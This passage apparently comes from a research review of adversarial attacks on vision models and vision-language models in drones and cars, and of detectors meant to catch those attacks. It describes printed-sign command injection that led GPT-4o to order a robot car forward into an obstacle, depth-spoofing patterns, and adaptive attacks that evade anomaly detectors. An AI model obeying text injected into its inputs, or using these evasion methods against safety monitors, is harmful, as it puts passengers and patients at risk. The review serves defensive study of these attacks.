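The attacks on sign readers target networks that output labels or positions. Some experimental drones and cars instead use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, such as an instruction to stop or continue. Developers hope that these models will cope better with unusual situations, but the models can also read words in images, which gives attackers a new way to manipulate them.

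In *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when somebody puts a written command in the camera's view. They assumed a black-box attacker who can query the model and knows the developer's instructions to it. Simply holding up a sign often failed, so the team used an automated search over wording and appearance to find signs that worked across many images.

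They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. The table gives how often each model produced the attacker's chosen answer on still images that the team had not used to design the signs:

| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing site for a drone | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
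| Finding a particular vehicle from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

In the driving task, InternVL gave the dangerous or wrong answer in about a third of cases even without an attack, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the sign accounted for nearly all of the errors.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the model's output determined the drone's destination. Without the attack, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a roof covered in debris had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone went to that roof in 92% of runs.

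The most physical test used a small robotic car, with a second robot blocking its path so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed the signs, placed them on the second robot or beside it, and took photographs with the car's own camera in varied lighting. GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL's rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

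None of these tests involved a production car. Ismail (2026) writes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink* that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. He notes that a self-driving car that misses a covered stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. The robot experiment did not test whether such an independent safety system would have overridden the model. Both models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

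CHAI's signs are large and readable, so they need not resemble the small perturbations that many defences are designed to detect. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that recognise injected text in the image or in the model's output. Such filtering may be difficult on a road, where the system has to obey some written signs and ignore others.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

Vehicles can also misjudge distance. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in the images from two lenses and measuring how far the point shifts between them:

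distance = focal length × spacing between the lenses / shift

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a spacing of 0.3 metres between lenses as common in self-driving systems. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the two images. If the object has regular stripes, the software may match a stripe in one image with the neighbouring stripe in the other. An error that added 15 pixels to the shift would halve the estimated distance to 10 metres.

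In September 2026 a team led by Sara Rampazzi reported that repeated patterns cause perception errors in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team used both simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is evidence that the error can happen but not of how often it does.

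The University of Florida's description of the weakness as "previously overlooked" is a bit strong, because Zhou, Yan and colleagues had already shown how projected light could make stereo systems detect obstacles that were not there. *DepthVanish* reported that adding regular gaps between the repeated textures on printed patches made the patches much more effective, including against a commercial depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* identified repetition as one of three critical features of such patches, and took the work outdoors with an unmanned ground vehicle carrying industrial cameras. The Florida work adds a demonstration that includes a driving system's response, and defences aimed at the matching error itself.

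Rampazzi also points out that a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. For conventional algorithms, her team developed a software change that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing the wrong distance. There is good reason to prefer fixing the underlying error to detecting signs of malice, because the fix would help with both the fence and the attack, and would leave the car with a usable distance, which rejecting the input would not.

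Damage to the camera can have a similar effect. In a test for *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera. Where the scratch produced a streak of light, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real surface was 21 metres away. The test did not involve a car. The researchers conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optical path rather than the depth output.

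## How detectors work and how well they score in the laboratory

Researchers can correct an underlying error, as Rampazzi's team did for repeated patterns, only if they know what it is. A detector is more general because it gives each input a suspicion score that should be high for altered inputs and low for legitimate ones, whatever the attack. Detectors differ mainly in what they check for signs of tampering, such as the network's internal values, its outputs, the image itself or the chip's power use. Published detection scores are often above 95%, but they depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose and how they counted errors.

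### Standard attacks and thresholds

Three attacks appear again and again in these tests, and Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, describe all of them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and ∇L describes how L changes with each input number, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that makes the answer worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps while keeping the total change within ε, much as Biggio and colleagues' attack does. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest successful change, as Szegedy and colleagues did.

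Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, distinguish supervised detectors, which learn from examples of known attacks, from unsupervised ones, which learn only from legitimate inputs. An unsupervised detector can still have a well-defined threshold, because the operator can choose an acceptable false alarm rate and work backwards from it. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a precise recipe. Score n legitimate inputs that played no part in building the detector, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score as the threshold, where

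k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the chosen false alarm rate. With 999 inputs and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. A new legitimate input then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, provided that it comes from the same source as the 999. If a hospital buys a new scanner, that condition fails and the false alarm rate may rise.

This procedure controls only false alarms. The detection rate at the resulting threshold depends on how far the attacks happen to push the score.

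### Training a second network on altered inputs

The most direct design is to generate many altered inputs, mix them with legitimate ones, and train a second network to tell the two apart. That network's output, an estimated probability of tampering, serves as the suspicion score. The design relies on attacks leaving consistent traces that a network can learn, even if people can't see them.

Metzen and colleagues used this approach in *On detecting adversarial perturbations* (2017). In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) say such detectors are effective against the attacks in their training data but may do worse against new ones. Raghuram and colleagues make a similar criticism of supervised detectors in general, including those that use more sophisticated measurements. The detectors' settings, like their weights, are often chosen using known attacks, so a good score may partly reflect how closely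 the test resembles the training.

### Distance from normal activations

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. A detector can record the activations that legitimate images produce and then measure how far a new image's activations are from them. Attacks may stand out because they make the network assign an image the wrong label without giving the image all the features that real members of that class share.

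Ordinary distance is a poor measure here, since some activations vary a lot between legitimate images and others hardly vary at all. The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues used for detection in 2018, corrects for this. For an image with activations z, the squared distance to the nearest class is

M(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the activations for class c and Σ is a table of how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Suppose that there are only two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image that is 0.5 away from the class average on the first activation scores 0.25. An image that is 0.5 away on the second scores 25, because legitimate images almost never stray that far in that direction.

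A deep network provides one such distance per layer, and the detector has to combine them. Lee and colleagues used a weighted sum and learned the weights from known attacks. Raghuram and colleagues therefore classify the method as supervised, even though computing the distances requires only legitimate images.

Raghuram and colleagues propose an alternative detector that does not need known attacks. At each layer, it finds the legitimate images whose activations are closest to those of the new image and counts how many belong to each class. If the network labels an image "truck" but most of its neighbours at an early layer are deer, the counts look unusual for a truck. The detector converts each layer's result into a p-value, the probability that a legitimate image would look at least this unusual, and combines the p-values into one score. It also compares the image with every class the image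 might really belong to, because an altered image originally belonged to some class.

### Changing the input slightly

An attack on an image often depends on a delicate pattern of pixel values. If a detector disturbs that pattern, the network's answer may change, whereas its answer for a legitimate image should stay much the same after a similar disturbance.

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues published in 2018, disturbs the pattern by simplifying the image, for example by using fewer colour levels or by smoothing the image so that neighbouring pixels blend. If software reduces 256 colour levels to 8, each new level covers 32 old ones, so pixel values of 100 and 108 become identical because both fall between 96 and 127. A change of 8 moves only about a quarter of starting values into a different level, so squeezing removes most of a perturbation of that size.

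The detector runs the network on both versions and adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities:

score = Σ_k | s_k(x) − s_k(squeezed x) |

The score ranges from 0 to 2. Take these invented probabilities for three labels:

| Image | Before squeezing | After squeezing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Altered | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 1.00 |

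A threshold set on legitimate images would probably lie between these two scores. The method doesn't need access to the network's internal values, but it requires running the network at least twice per image.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, disturb the image by covering part of it. They slide a dark square across the picture and run the classifier at each position. The score is the average uncertainty of the answers, measured as entropy:

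H = (1/n) Σ_i ( − Σ_j p_ij log₂ p_ij )

where n is the number of positions and p_ij is the probability of label j with the square at position i. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two labels give an entropy of 0.47, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 1. In the example that Li and colleagues illustrate, the label of a legitimate image barely changed as the square moved, but the labels of altered images jumped about and confidence dropped sharply.

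They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, using nine attacks. Detection accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5%. Since they paired altered images with their originals, guessing would be right about half the time, so a detector at the low end of that range is not very useful.

### Comparing a network's layers

Yun and colleagues started from the observation that an attack's effect grows unevenly as it passes through a network. They compared each image with an altered copy, measured how much the activations differed at each layer, and divided each layer's difference by the previous layer's. This ratio shows where the network amplifies the change.

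Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, attacks pushed at least one ratio above its normal limit 87.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for harmless changes to an image. On average, the largest ratio accounted for about 70% of the total. These strong results aren't detection rates, because calculating the ratios requires the original image, which a deployed detector never has.

The detector therefore uses an indirect test that needs only one image. Yun and colleagues train small networks on legitimate images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If an attack has caused a sudden shift partway through, the last layer no longer matches the earlier ones and the reconstruction fails. The score multiplies two quantities, one for how concentrated the reconstruction errors are in a few layers and one for how large they are on average:

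score = (log m − entropy of the errors) × log(average error)

where m is the number of layers the small networks reconstruct. The entropy is calculated after a softmax turns the errors into shares that add up to 1. With four layers, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 score 0, because they are perfectly even. Errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8 have the same average but score about 0.95.

This test can't examine the network's final output, since there is no later layer from which to reconstruct it. The detector therefore computes a second score by applying slight, learned changes to the image and checking whether the output moves unusually far compared with the activations. It uses legitimate images to put both scores on a common scale, then squares and adds them.

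Yun and colleagues fitted their detector without using any attacks, and they report strong detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the larger ImageNet collection. Their main practical argument is that it needs fewer computing resources. A competing detector relied on an external model with almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier it protected, which would be a serious burden in a car or a medical device.

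### Requiring two decision rules to agree

Li and Shoukry's system, KoALA, stores a typical list of activations, called a prototype, for each class. It labels each image twice by finding the nearest prototype, using a different measure of closeness each time, and rejects the image if the two labels differ. It therefore has no suspicion score to compare with a threshold.

One rule uses KL divergence, which measures how much two lists of proportions differ and is sensitive to many small changes. The other counts the activations that differ from the prototype by more than a set multiple of the average difference, so it responds to a few large changes. Li and Shoukry reason that an attacker who can make only limited changes must either spread them out or concentrate them, and will struggle to fool both rules.

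An invented example with four activations shows how the rules can disagree. Let the image's activations be 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and use 0.75 as the multiple, as in the paper's main experiments:

| Prototype | Activations | KL divergence | Number of large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Class B | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.20 | 1 |

Class A is nearer by the first rule and class B by the second, so the system rejects the image.

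The rules need to agree on clean images, which they don't do by default. Before Li and Shoukry adjusted the classifier to make them agree, accuracy on clean images in one CIFAR-10 test was only 5.26%, mostly because of false alarms. Their adjustment uses only clean images, so the detector's training does not include the test attacks.

They also tested an extended version, KoALA+, which adds artificial activations to push the prototypes further apart. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, alongside feature squeezing and MagNet, an older detector that checks how well a separate network can reconstruct an image:

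| Detector | PGD | FGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoALA+ | 71.26% | 73.54% | 68.78% |
| Feature squeezing | 100% | 5% | 14% |
| MagNet | 0% | 55% | 72% |

With KoALA+, the system classified 87% of clean images correctly and rejected or mislabelled the rest. The table has no equivalent figure for the other two detectors, and inventors of a new detector have little incentive to tune the old ones carefully. Even so, the table shows that testing only one attack can be misleading, since a paper that tested only PGD would make feature squeezing look perfect and MagNet useless.

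KoALA's headline recall on CIFAR-10 is much higher, at 0.97. Recall normally means the detection rate, but here it also counts an altered image as a success if the system accepts it and labels it correctly. That is a reasonable way to score the whole system and matches Tramèr's formal criterion, but the share of attacks that would set off an alarm is closer to 70%.

The basic version did far worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes than CIFAR-10. Against PGD with ε = 2/255, it rejected or correctly labelled 85% of altered images, but it also rejected or mislabelled 2,206 of 5,000 clean ones (44%). On CIFAR-10, the figures were 81% and 5.2%. The 5.2% may be too low, because another table in the paper lists a clean accuracy of 85.04% for the same pair of rules, which would mean errors on about 15% of clean images.

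Li and Shoukry also prove that the rules must disagree if the prototypes are far enough apart and several other conditions hold. The system caught every attack on images that met these conditions, but only 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 510 of 5,000 Tiny-ImageNet images met them.

One of their side experiments shows that a detector can score better because the classifier underneath it has become easier to break. Adding a third rule raised recall on Tiny-ImageNet to 0.94, apparently because attacks scrambled the activations so badly that all three rules gave random answers, which seldom agree.

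### Features of the image alone

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, ignore the protected network completely. Their detector reduces each image to 51 numbers:

- 9 describe how the image's detail is divided between coarse and fine patterns.
- 39 describe how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and in which directions.
- 2 describe edges and texture.
- 1 measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

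A small classifier then learns to separate altered from legitimate images. The rationale is that perturbations usually add fine detail that natural photographs lack. The results partly support this, since the measures of detail and brightness change contributed most to the classifier's decisions.

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that altered and clean images are separable, but it only constructs a line dividing one particular image from its altered copy. Such a line exists whenever the two images differ. The proof doesn't show that a single line can separate all altered images from all clean ones.

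The experiments are better evidence. They cover FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of altered ImageNet pictures. When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85%. When the attacks differed, it ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. These are the results for one version of the detector, trained on C&W:

| Test attack | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C&W (seen in training) | 99.50% | 99.93% |
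| FGSM | 99.00% | 99.79% |
| PGD | 99.30% | 99.89% |
| DAmageNet | 86.17% | 99.19% |

FGSM, PGD and C&W all use the network's gradients, so it isn't very surprising that a detector trained on one recognises the others. DAmageNet is a harder test.

The last row also shows that AUROC can be a poor guide to performance in use. The detector still ranked nearly all altered images above nearly all legitimate ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new attack. With equal numbers of each, 86.17% accuracy could mean that the detector missed about 28% of attacks and raised no false alarms, or caught every attack and rejected about 28% of legitimate images. These two kinds of error would affect a hospital very differently. Moving the threshold would fix much of the problem, but an operator would need examples of the new attack to know where to set it.

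Other detectors transferred less well in the same experiments. HSGL, which looks for unusual patterns in which of a network's units are active, scored above 98% on attacks it had trained on but averaged between 84% and 86% on others. The paper describes the DAmageNet collection as reserved for testing, yet it also reports results for detectors trained on it.

Yang and colleagues also tested their detector on visual jailbreaks, in which an attacker alters an image to make a vision-language model obey a harmful request. Accuracy was lowest, at 86.82%, when perturbations were limited to 16/255 and so least visible, and rose to 98.20% when their size was unlimited. These results are weak evidence of how the detector would handle readable signs like those of Burbano and colleagues.

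### Measuring a chip's power use

Some device owners can't inspect the network running on their device because the supplier provides only a locked program. Paul and Zuzak propose monitoring the chip's power supply instead. Different activations involve different calculations, which draw slightly different amounts of current.

The AdvScan detector needs a small resistor in the chip's power supply line. Before deployment, the owner runs about 100 legitimate inputs from each class and records the voltage across the resistor while the chip calculates the network's final layer. A filter removes most of the noise. One recording per class becomes the template, and the detector measures how closely the others correlate with it to set a normal range. In use, it compares each new recording with the template for the label the network has just given. If the network labels an altered "0" as "6", the chip's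 power use should match the "6" template less closely than normal.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and spoken commands, with FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks. Out of 318,400 inputs, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The researchers built the templates only from legitimate inputs, but they chose which layer to monitor by seeing where a PGD example stood out most.

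AdvScan's exact detection rate is unclear. The abstract gives it as 99.984%, but in the results that figure is the share of all inputs, legitimate and altered, that AdvScan classified correctly on one of the two chips. The paper doesn't report how many inputs were attacks. If half were, the overall detection rate would be 99.975%, so the ambiguity matters little in practice unless attacks were a small minority.

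There is a more serious puzzle in the statistics. AdvScan flags an input when a t-test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵, and the published formula is

t = (average − new value) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the normal similarity values and n is their number. Dividing s by √n is right for testing an average, but a single recording naturally varies much more than an average does. With 100 reference values, this formula would flag any recording more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the average. If the values follow a normal distribution, as the paper argues, that would include about 64% of legitimate inputs. This is incompatible with zero false alarms, so the software presumably calculated something different from the published formula. An independent replication would be valuable before anyone relies on these results.

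The evidence for why the method works is also incomplete. Paul and Zuzak altered images of zeros so that the network read them as sixes, and found that the final activations were far from those of normal zeros. But genuine sixes would also be far from normal zeros, so the altered zeros need to be compared with genuine sixes. Paul and Zuzak made that comparison for power use but not for activations.

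AdvScan adds about 1.6 milliseconds per input when it runs on the same chip, which is fast enough for many uses. It can't distinguish an attack from a hardware fault, and ageing components can cause false alarms until the owner records new templates.

### When the protected network changes

A detector that reads activations depends on the network that produces them. When carmakers and medical suppliers update their software, the new network may have a different number of activations with different meanings. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, examine whether a detector can still work after such a change.

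One method divides the detector into two parts. The first translates the activations from several layers into a standard format, and the second looks for suspicious relationships between those layers. When the classifier changes, the researchers retrain only the first part, using the old network's activations for the same images as a guide.

The tests covered three replacements of one classifier by another, on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections. Overall, the adapted detector had a higher AUROC than a new one trained from scratch, and the benefit was greatest when there was plenty of data for the new network. With very little data, the detector trained from scratch did about as well, which is a bit disappointing because reuse is most needed when data is scarce.

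FeatureLens avoids the problem because it does not use the network. AdvScan is affected more severely, since it needs new templates when the chip changes as well as when the network does. A detector's published score therefore applies to a particular combination of network and hardware, and the manufacturer of a regulated product would need to test again after a substantial update.

### The gap between test images and high-risk uses

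Almost all of these recent experiments use CIFAR-10 because it is small, free and familiar, which makes detectors easier to compare. But its pictures of deer and trucks have little in common with chest X-rays or images of a road at night. A detector that relies on fine detail could behave quite differently on medical scans, which have different kinds of noise, and both its detection rate and its false alarm rate are likely to change.

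The attacks are also narrower than those on real vehicles. The experiments add perturbations directly to the digital input, whereas the stickers, projected images and printed commands in the physical tests reached the network through a camera. The recent detectors' scores do not show whether these detectors would catch the patches that hid stop signs from one of the four commercial cars.

Small tests can't establish very low false alarm rates. FeatureLens had at most 2,000 test images per attack in its main experiments, half of them legitimate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 legitimate images, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. A detector with that rate would raise frequent false alarms if it checked every camera frame.

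The standard versions of FGSM, PGD and C&W are designed to fool only the classifier. They are not designed to keep the activations, fine detail or power use normal, so a detector that measures any of these has an advantage that it would lose against an adaptive attacker.

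## How detectors fare against attackers who know about them

An adaptive attacker looks for an input x′ that meets three conditions:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≤ t,

where g is the detector's suspicion score and t is its threshold. A high detection rate against a standard attack shows that the inputs found by that attack usually break the third condition, but other inputs may still meet all three. Suppose that 1% of the wrongly labelled images within ε would get past the detector. The detector would catch 99% of attacks that picked among those images at random, but an attacker who searched for the remaining 1% might succeed every time.

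The only practical way to test whether a detector withstands attackers who know about it is to have someone who knows how it works try hard to evade it. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2017 and have usually succeeded.

### Altered medical scans

Several teams had reported detecting altered medical images with nearly 100% accuracy. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) investigated why these images were so easy to spot and whether an attacker could hide them from detectors.

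Part of the explanation is mathematical. Imagine a network that labels scans "healthy" (0) or "diseased" (1), and an attacker who wants the answer "diseased". The direction in which a standard attack pushes activation i in the last hidden layer depends on the gradient

(1 − p)(w_i0 − w_i1)

where p is the probability that the network currently gives to "diseased", and w_i0 and w_i1 are the weights that connect the activation to the two labels. The weights are fixed and 1 − p is always positive, so the sign never changes. Step after step, the attack pushes each activation the same way, until many of them are far outside their normal range.

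Small changes to medical images also raised the network's activations unusually easily. Yao and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 1/256, trying to raise the activations as far as possible. In one late layer, the average activation rose to about 5.5 times its normal value for retinal photographs, but only about 1.4 times for CIFAR-10 pictures.

This sensitivity makes careless attacks conspicuous, but it also gives a careful attacker more room to hide. The researchers tested six detectors against a standard attack and then against a version that also tried to keep the activations typical of normal scans. One detector was not much better than guessing even against the standard attack. These are the AUROCs of the other five:

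| What the detector uses | Retina, standard | Retina, adaptive | Chest X-ray, standard | Chest X-ray, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of normal activations nearby | 99.0% | 74.2% | 100% | 73.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 6.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Spacing of neighbouring activations | 99.8% | 78.3% | 100% | 48.6% |
| A simple trained classifier | 99.5% | 28.6% | 100% | 16.7% |
| A second neural network | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 31.8% |

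An AUROC of zero means that the detector scored the altered X-rays as more normal than the genuine ones. A defender who noticed this could start rejecting scans that score as too normal, but the attacker could then aim for the scores that genuine scans usually get.

The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights. In a further test on retinal photographs, the attacker knew only the network's design but could make changes of up to 4/256. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC still fell from 100% to 9.1%. However, the attack designed to evade detection fooled the network only 68.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the standard version. A longer study, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), added a private collection of three-dimensional scans and found these scans more vulnerable than two-dimensional images.

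### Ten detectors in 2017

The medical results fit a pattern that Carlini and Wagner had already found in ordinary images (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017). They re-tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its type and training method, and one who knew everything about it, including its weights.

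Six of the ten methods were much less effective than believed even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than most of the designers had. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. The fully informed attacker beat all ten methods. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

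One of the failures shows how a real statistical difference can mislead researchers. The detector looked for unusual patterns of variation in images of handwritten digits and found them in altered images. But Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the images' borders, where pixels in this dataset are almost always exactly zero and a typical attack makes them slightly positive. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border, the difference disappeared.

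The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejected inputs for which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. Their second attack succeeded 98% of the time, so if they had stopped after the first, they would have wrongly reported that the detector was fairly robust.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

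According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and got around all of them, although ten had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

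Five of the thirteen involve detection. For the four that work on images, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system handles correctly despite the attack:

- A detector that compares the network's raw scores before and after adding noise fell to 0% on CIFAR-10.
- A more elaborate system, which combines several models with a rejection step, fell to 1%.
- A system with a separate detector for each class fell from 30% to 11%.
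- A detector that combines a noise test with a measure of how easily an image changes label fell below 1%, and it flagged none of the altered images.

The fifth detector checks whether a speech recogniser transcribes the start of a recording consistently. The new attack evaded it every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an unprotected recogniser.

Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the new results. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, so they aren't a random sample and can't give a failure rate for defences in general. But the researchers chose them before knowing the results, so selection can't easily explain why all thirteen failed.

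A common mistake was to test a new defence by reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one. Tramèr and colleagues observe that, for any given attack, one can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving an old attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness, even if that attack was adaptive when first used.

### How to check whether an attack was strong enough

When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a check that helps to tell which. It works like testing a metal detector by burying a coin:

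1. Change the last part of the defended network so that, for every test image, there is certain to be an altered image within ε that gets a different label.
2. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this changed network.
3. Count how often the attack finds such an image. If it succeeds for fewer than 95% of test images, it was too weak to support the original claim.

The researchers also try random guessing, because finding something that is easy to hit by chance proves very little.

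Detectors need a second version of the check because an attack that ignores the detector might pass the first by luck, if the detector rarely rejects anything in the changed task. The second version reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack has to find images that the detector would normally reject. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to thirteen published defences, some of them among the earlier thirteen. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the check, including those of all three detectors. One of those detectors had a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its designers' attack ignored the detector and found the planted images only 26% of the time in the first version of the check and 63% in the second. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector found them 99% of the time and reduced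 the robust accuracy to below 12%.

The check also missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the designers had a sound attack but ran it with the wrong target, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, random guessing found the planted images more than 75% of the time. Passing the check is therefore only a minimum requirement. A defence that fails it may still be strong, but the evidence for it is inadequate. It is still useful to ask of any new detector whether its designers have shown that their attack can find a weakness they know is there.

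### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether sixteen out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to catch unfamiliar scenes, could also catch attacks. They judged all sixteen inadequate. The test was easy by the standards above, because the attacks targeted only the classifier.

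Nine of the sixteen detectors had an AUROC below 1% against PGD on ImageNet images with a widely used network. This is probably because PGD makes the network very confident in its wrong answer, and many of these detectors treat high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar.

Two detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance did much better against PGD, with AUROCs of 99.95% and 95.23%. But the first detector's AUROC fell to 52.93% against FGSM, a simpler attack, and random guessing would score 50%. Yao and colleagues' results on medical scans suggest that an adaptive attacker could also defeat this type of detector.

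### Detectors that watch for repeated queries

Some detectors, like one of the defences in NeuralSentinel, store past inputs and look for suspicious sequences of queries. GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet are three recent examples, and their designers reported that a leading adaptive attack never succeeded against them. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) re-tested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

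GWAD and QPA failed against an attack that was already well known. Their designers had relied mainly on the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ali and colleagues instead limited the largest single change (the L∞ distance). With that limit set at ε = 0.05, or about 13 on the scale from 0 to 255, the attack succeeded against GWAD more than 99% of the time. Against QPA, its success rate rose from 1% under the L2 limit to 32.5% under the L∞ limit.

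AdvQDet resisted attacks much better. Ali and colleagues confirmed that the earlier adaptive attack never succeeded against it, and the well-known attack succeeded on only 4.5% of images. The network mislabelled all of those on the first query, before there was any sequence to detect. A new attack designed for this kind of detector succeeded on 21% of images in one run and 39% after nine restarts, assuming that the operator had cleared the stored history before each restart. With 21 restarts and ε raised to 0.09, it succeeded on 75.5%.

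The false alarms may be a bigger problem for high-risk uses. On a collection of German traffic signs, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 99.5% of the signs for an 80 km/h limit because they resembled other signs. With a stricter definition of similarity, it still wrongly flagged 72.63%. For stop signs, the stricter definition cut the rate from 16.41% to 0.5%. When AdvQDet flags an image, the system returns the label it gave to the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm could produce the wrong speed limit.

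Filters that screen requests to language models face a similar difficulty, since an attacker can reword a rejected request and try again.

### What raising the attacker's cost is worth

Defenders can fairly reply that most of these tests are harsher than real life. Few attackers have the weights of a carmaker's model, many won't know that a detector is present, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign may get only one chance to fool each passing car. Wang and colleagues' patches, for example, rarely fooled commercial cars. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a proper adaptive attack must be carefully designed by hand for each defence, which partly supports the defenders. A detector could therefore deter many people who can download an attack but lack the expertise to design one.

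The re-evaluations include some measurements of how much the cost rises. For images, the table gives the increase in the average L2 change that a fully informed attacker needed. For speech, it gives the increase in the median largest change to the recording:

| Detector | Increase in the change needed |
|---|---|
| Network with an extra "altered" label, digits | 10% |
| Metzen and colleagues' detector, CIFAR-10 | 34% |
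| Randomly switching off parts of the network, digits | 80% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network, CIFAR-10 | About 400% |
| Consistency check for speech | 12% |

The best of these results is the fivefold increase in the size of the changes on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them. On digits, an 80% increase brought the changes close to being visible. Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for future work.

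Keeping the detector's weights secret added little protection. Against the network with an extra label, an attacker who had to train a substitute succeeded 98% of the time, with changes to the inputs only 4% larger than the same attacker needed against an unprotected network. But Carlini and Wagner gave this attacker training data of similar size and quality to the defender's, which might be hard to obtain if the defender is a hospital with private scans.

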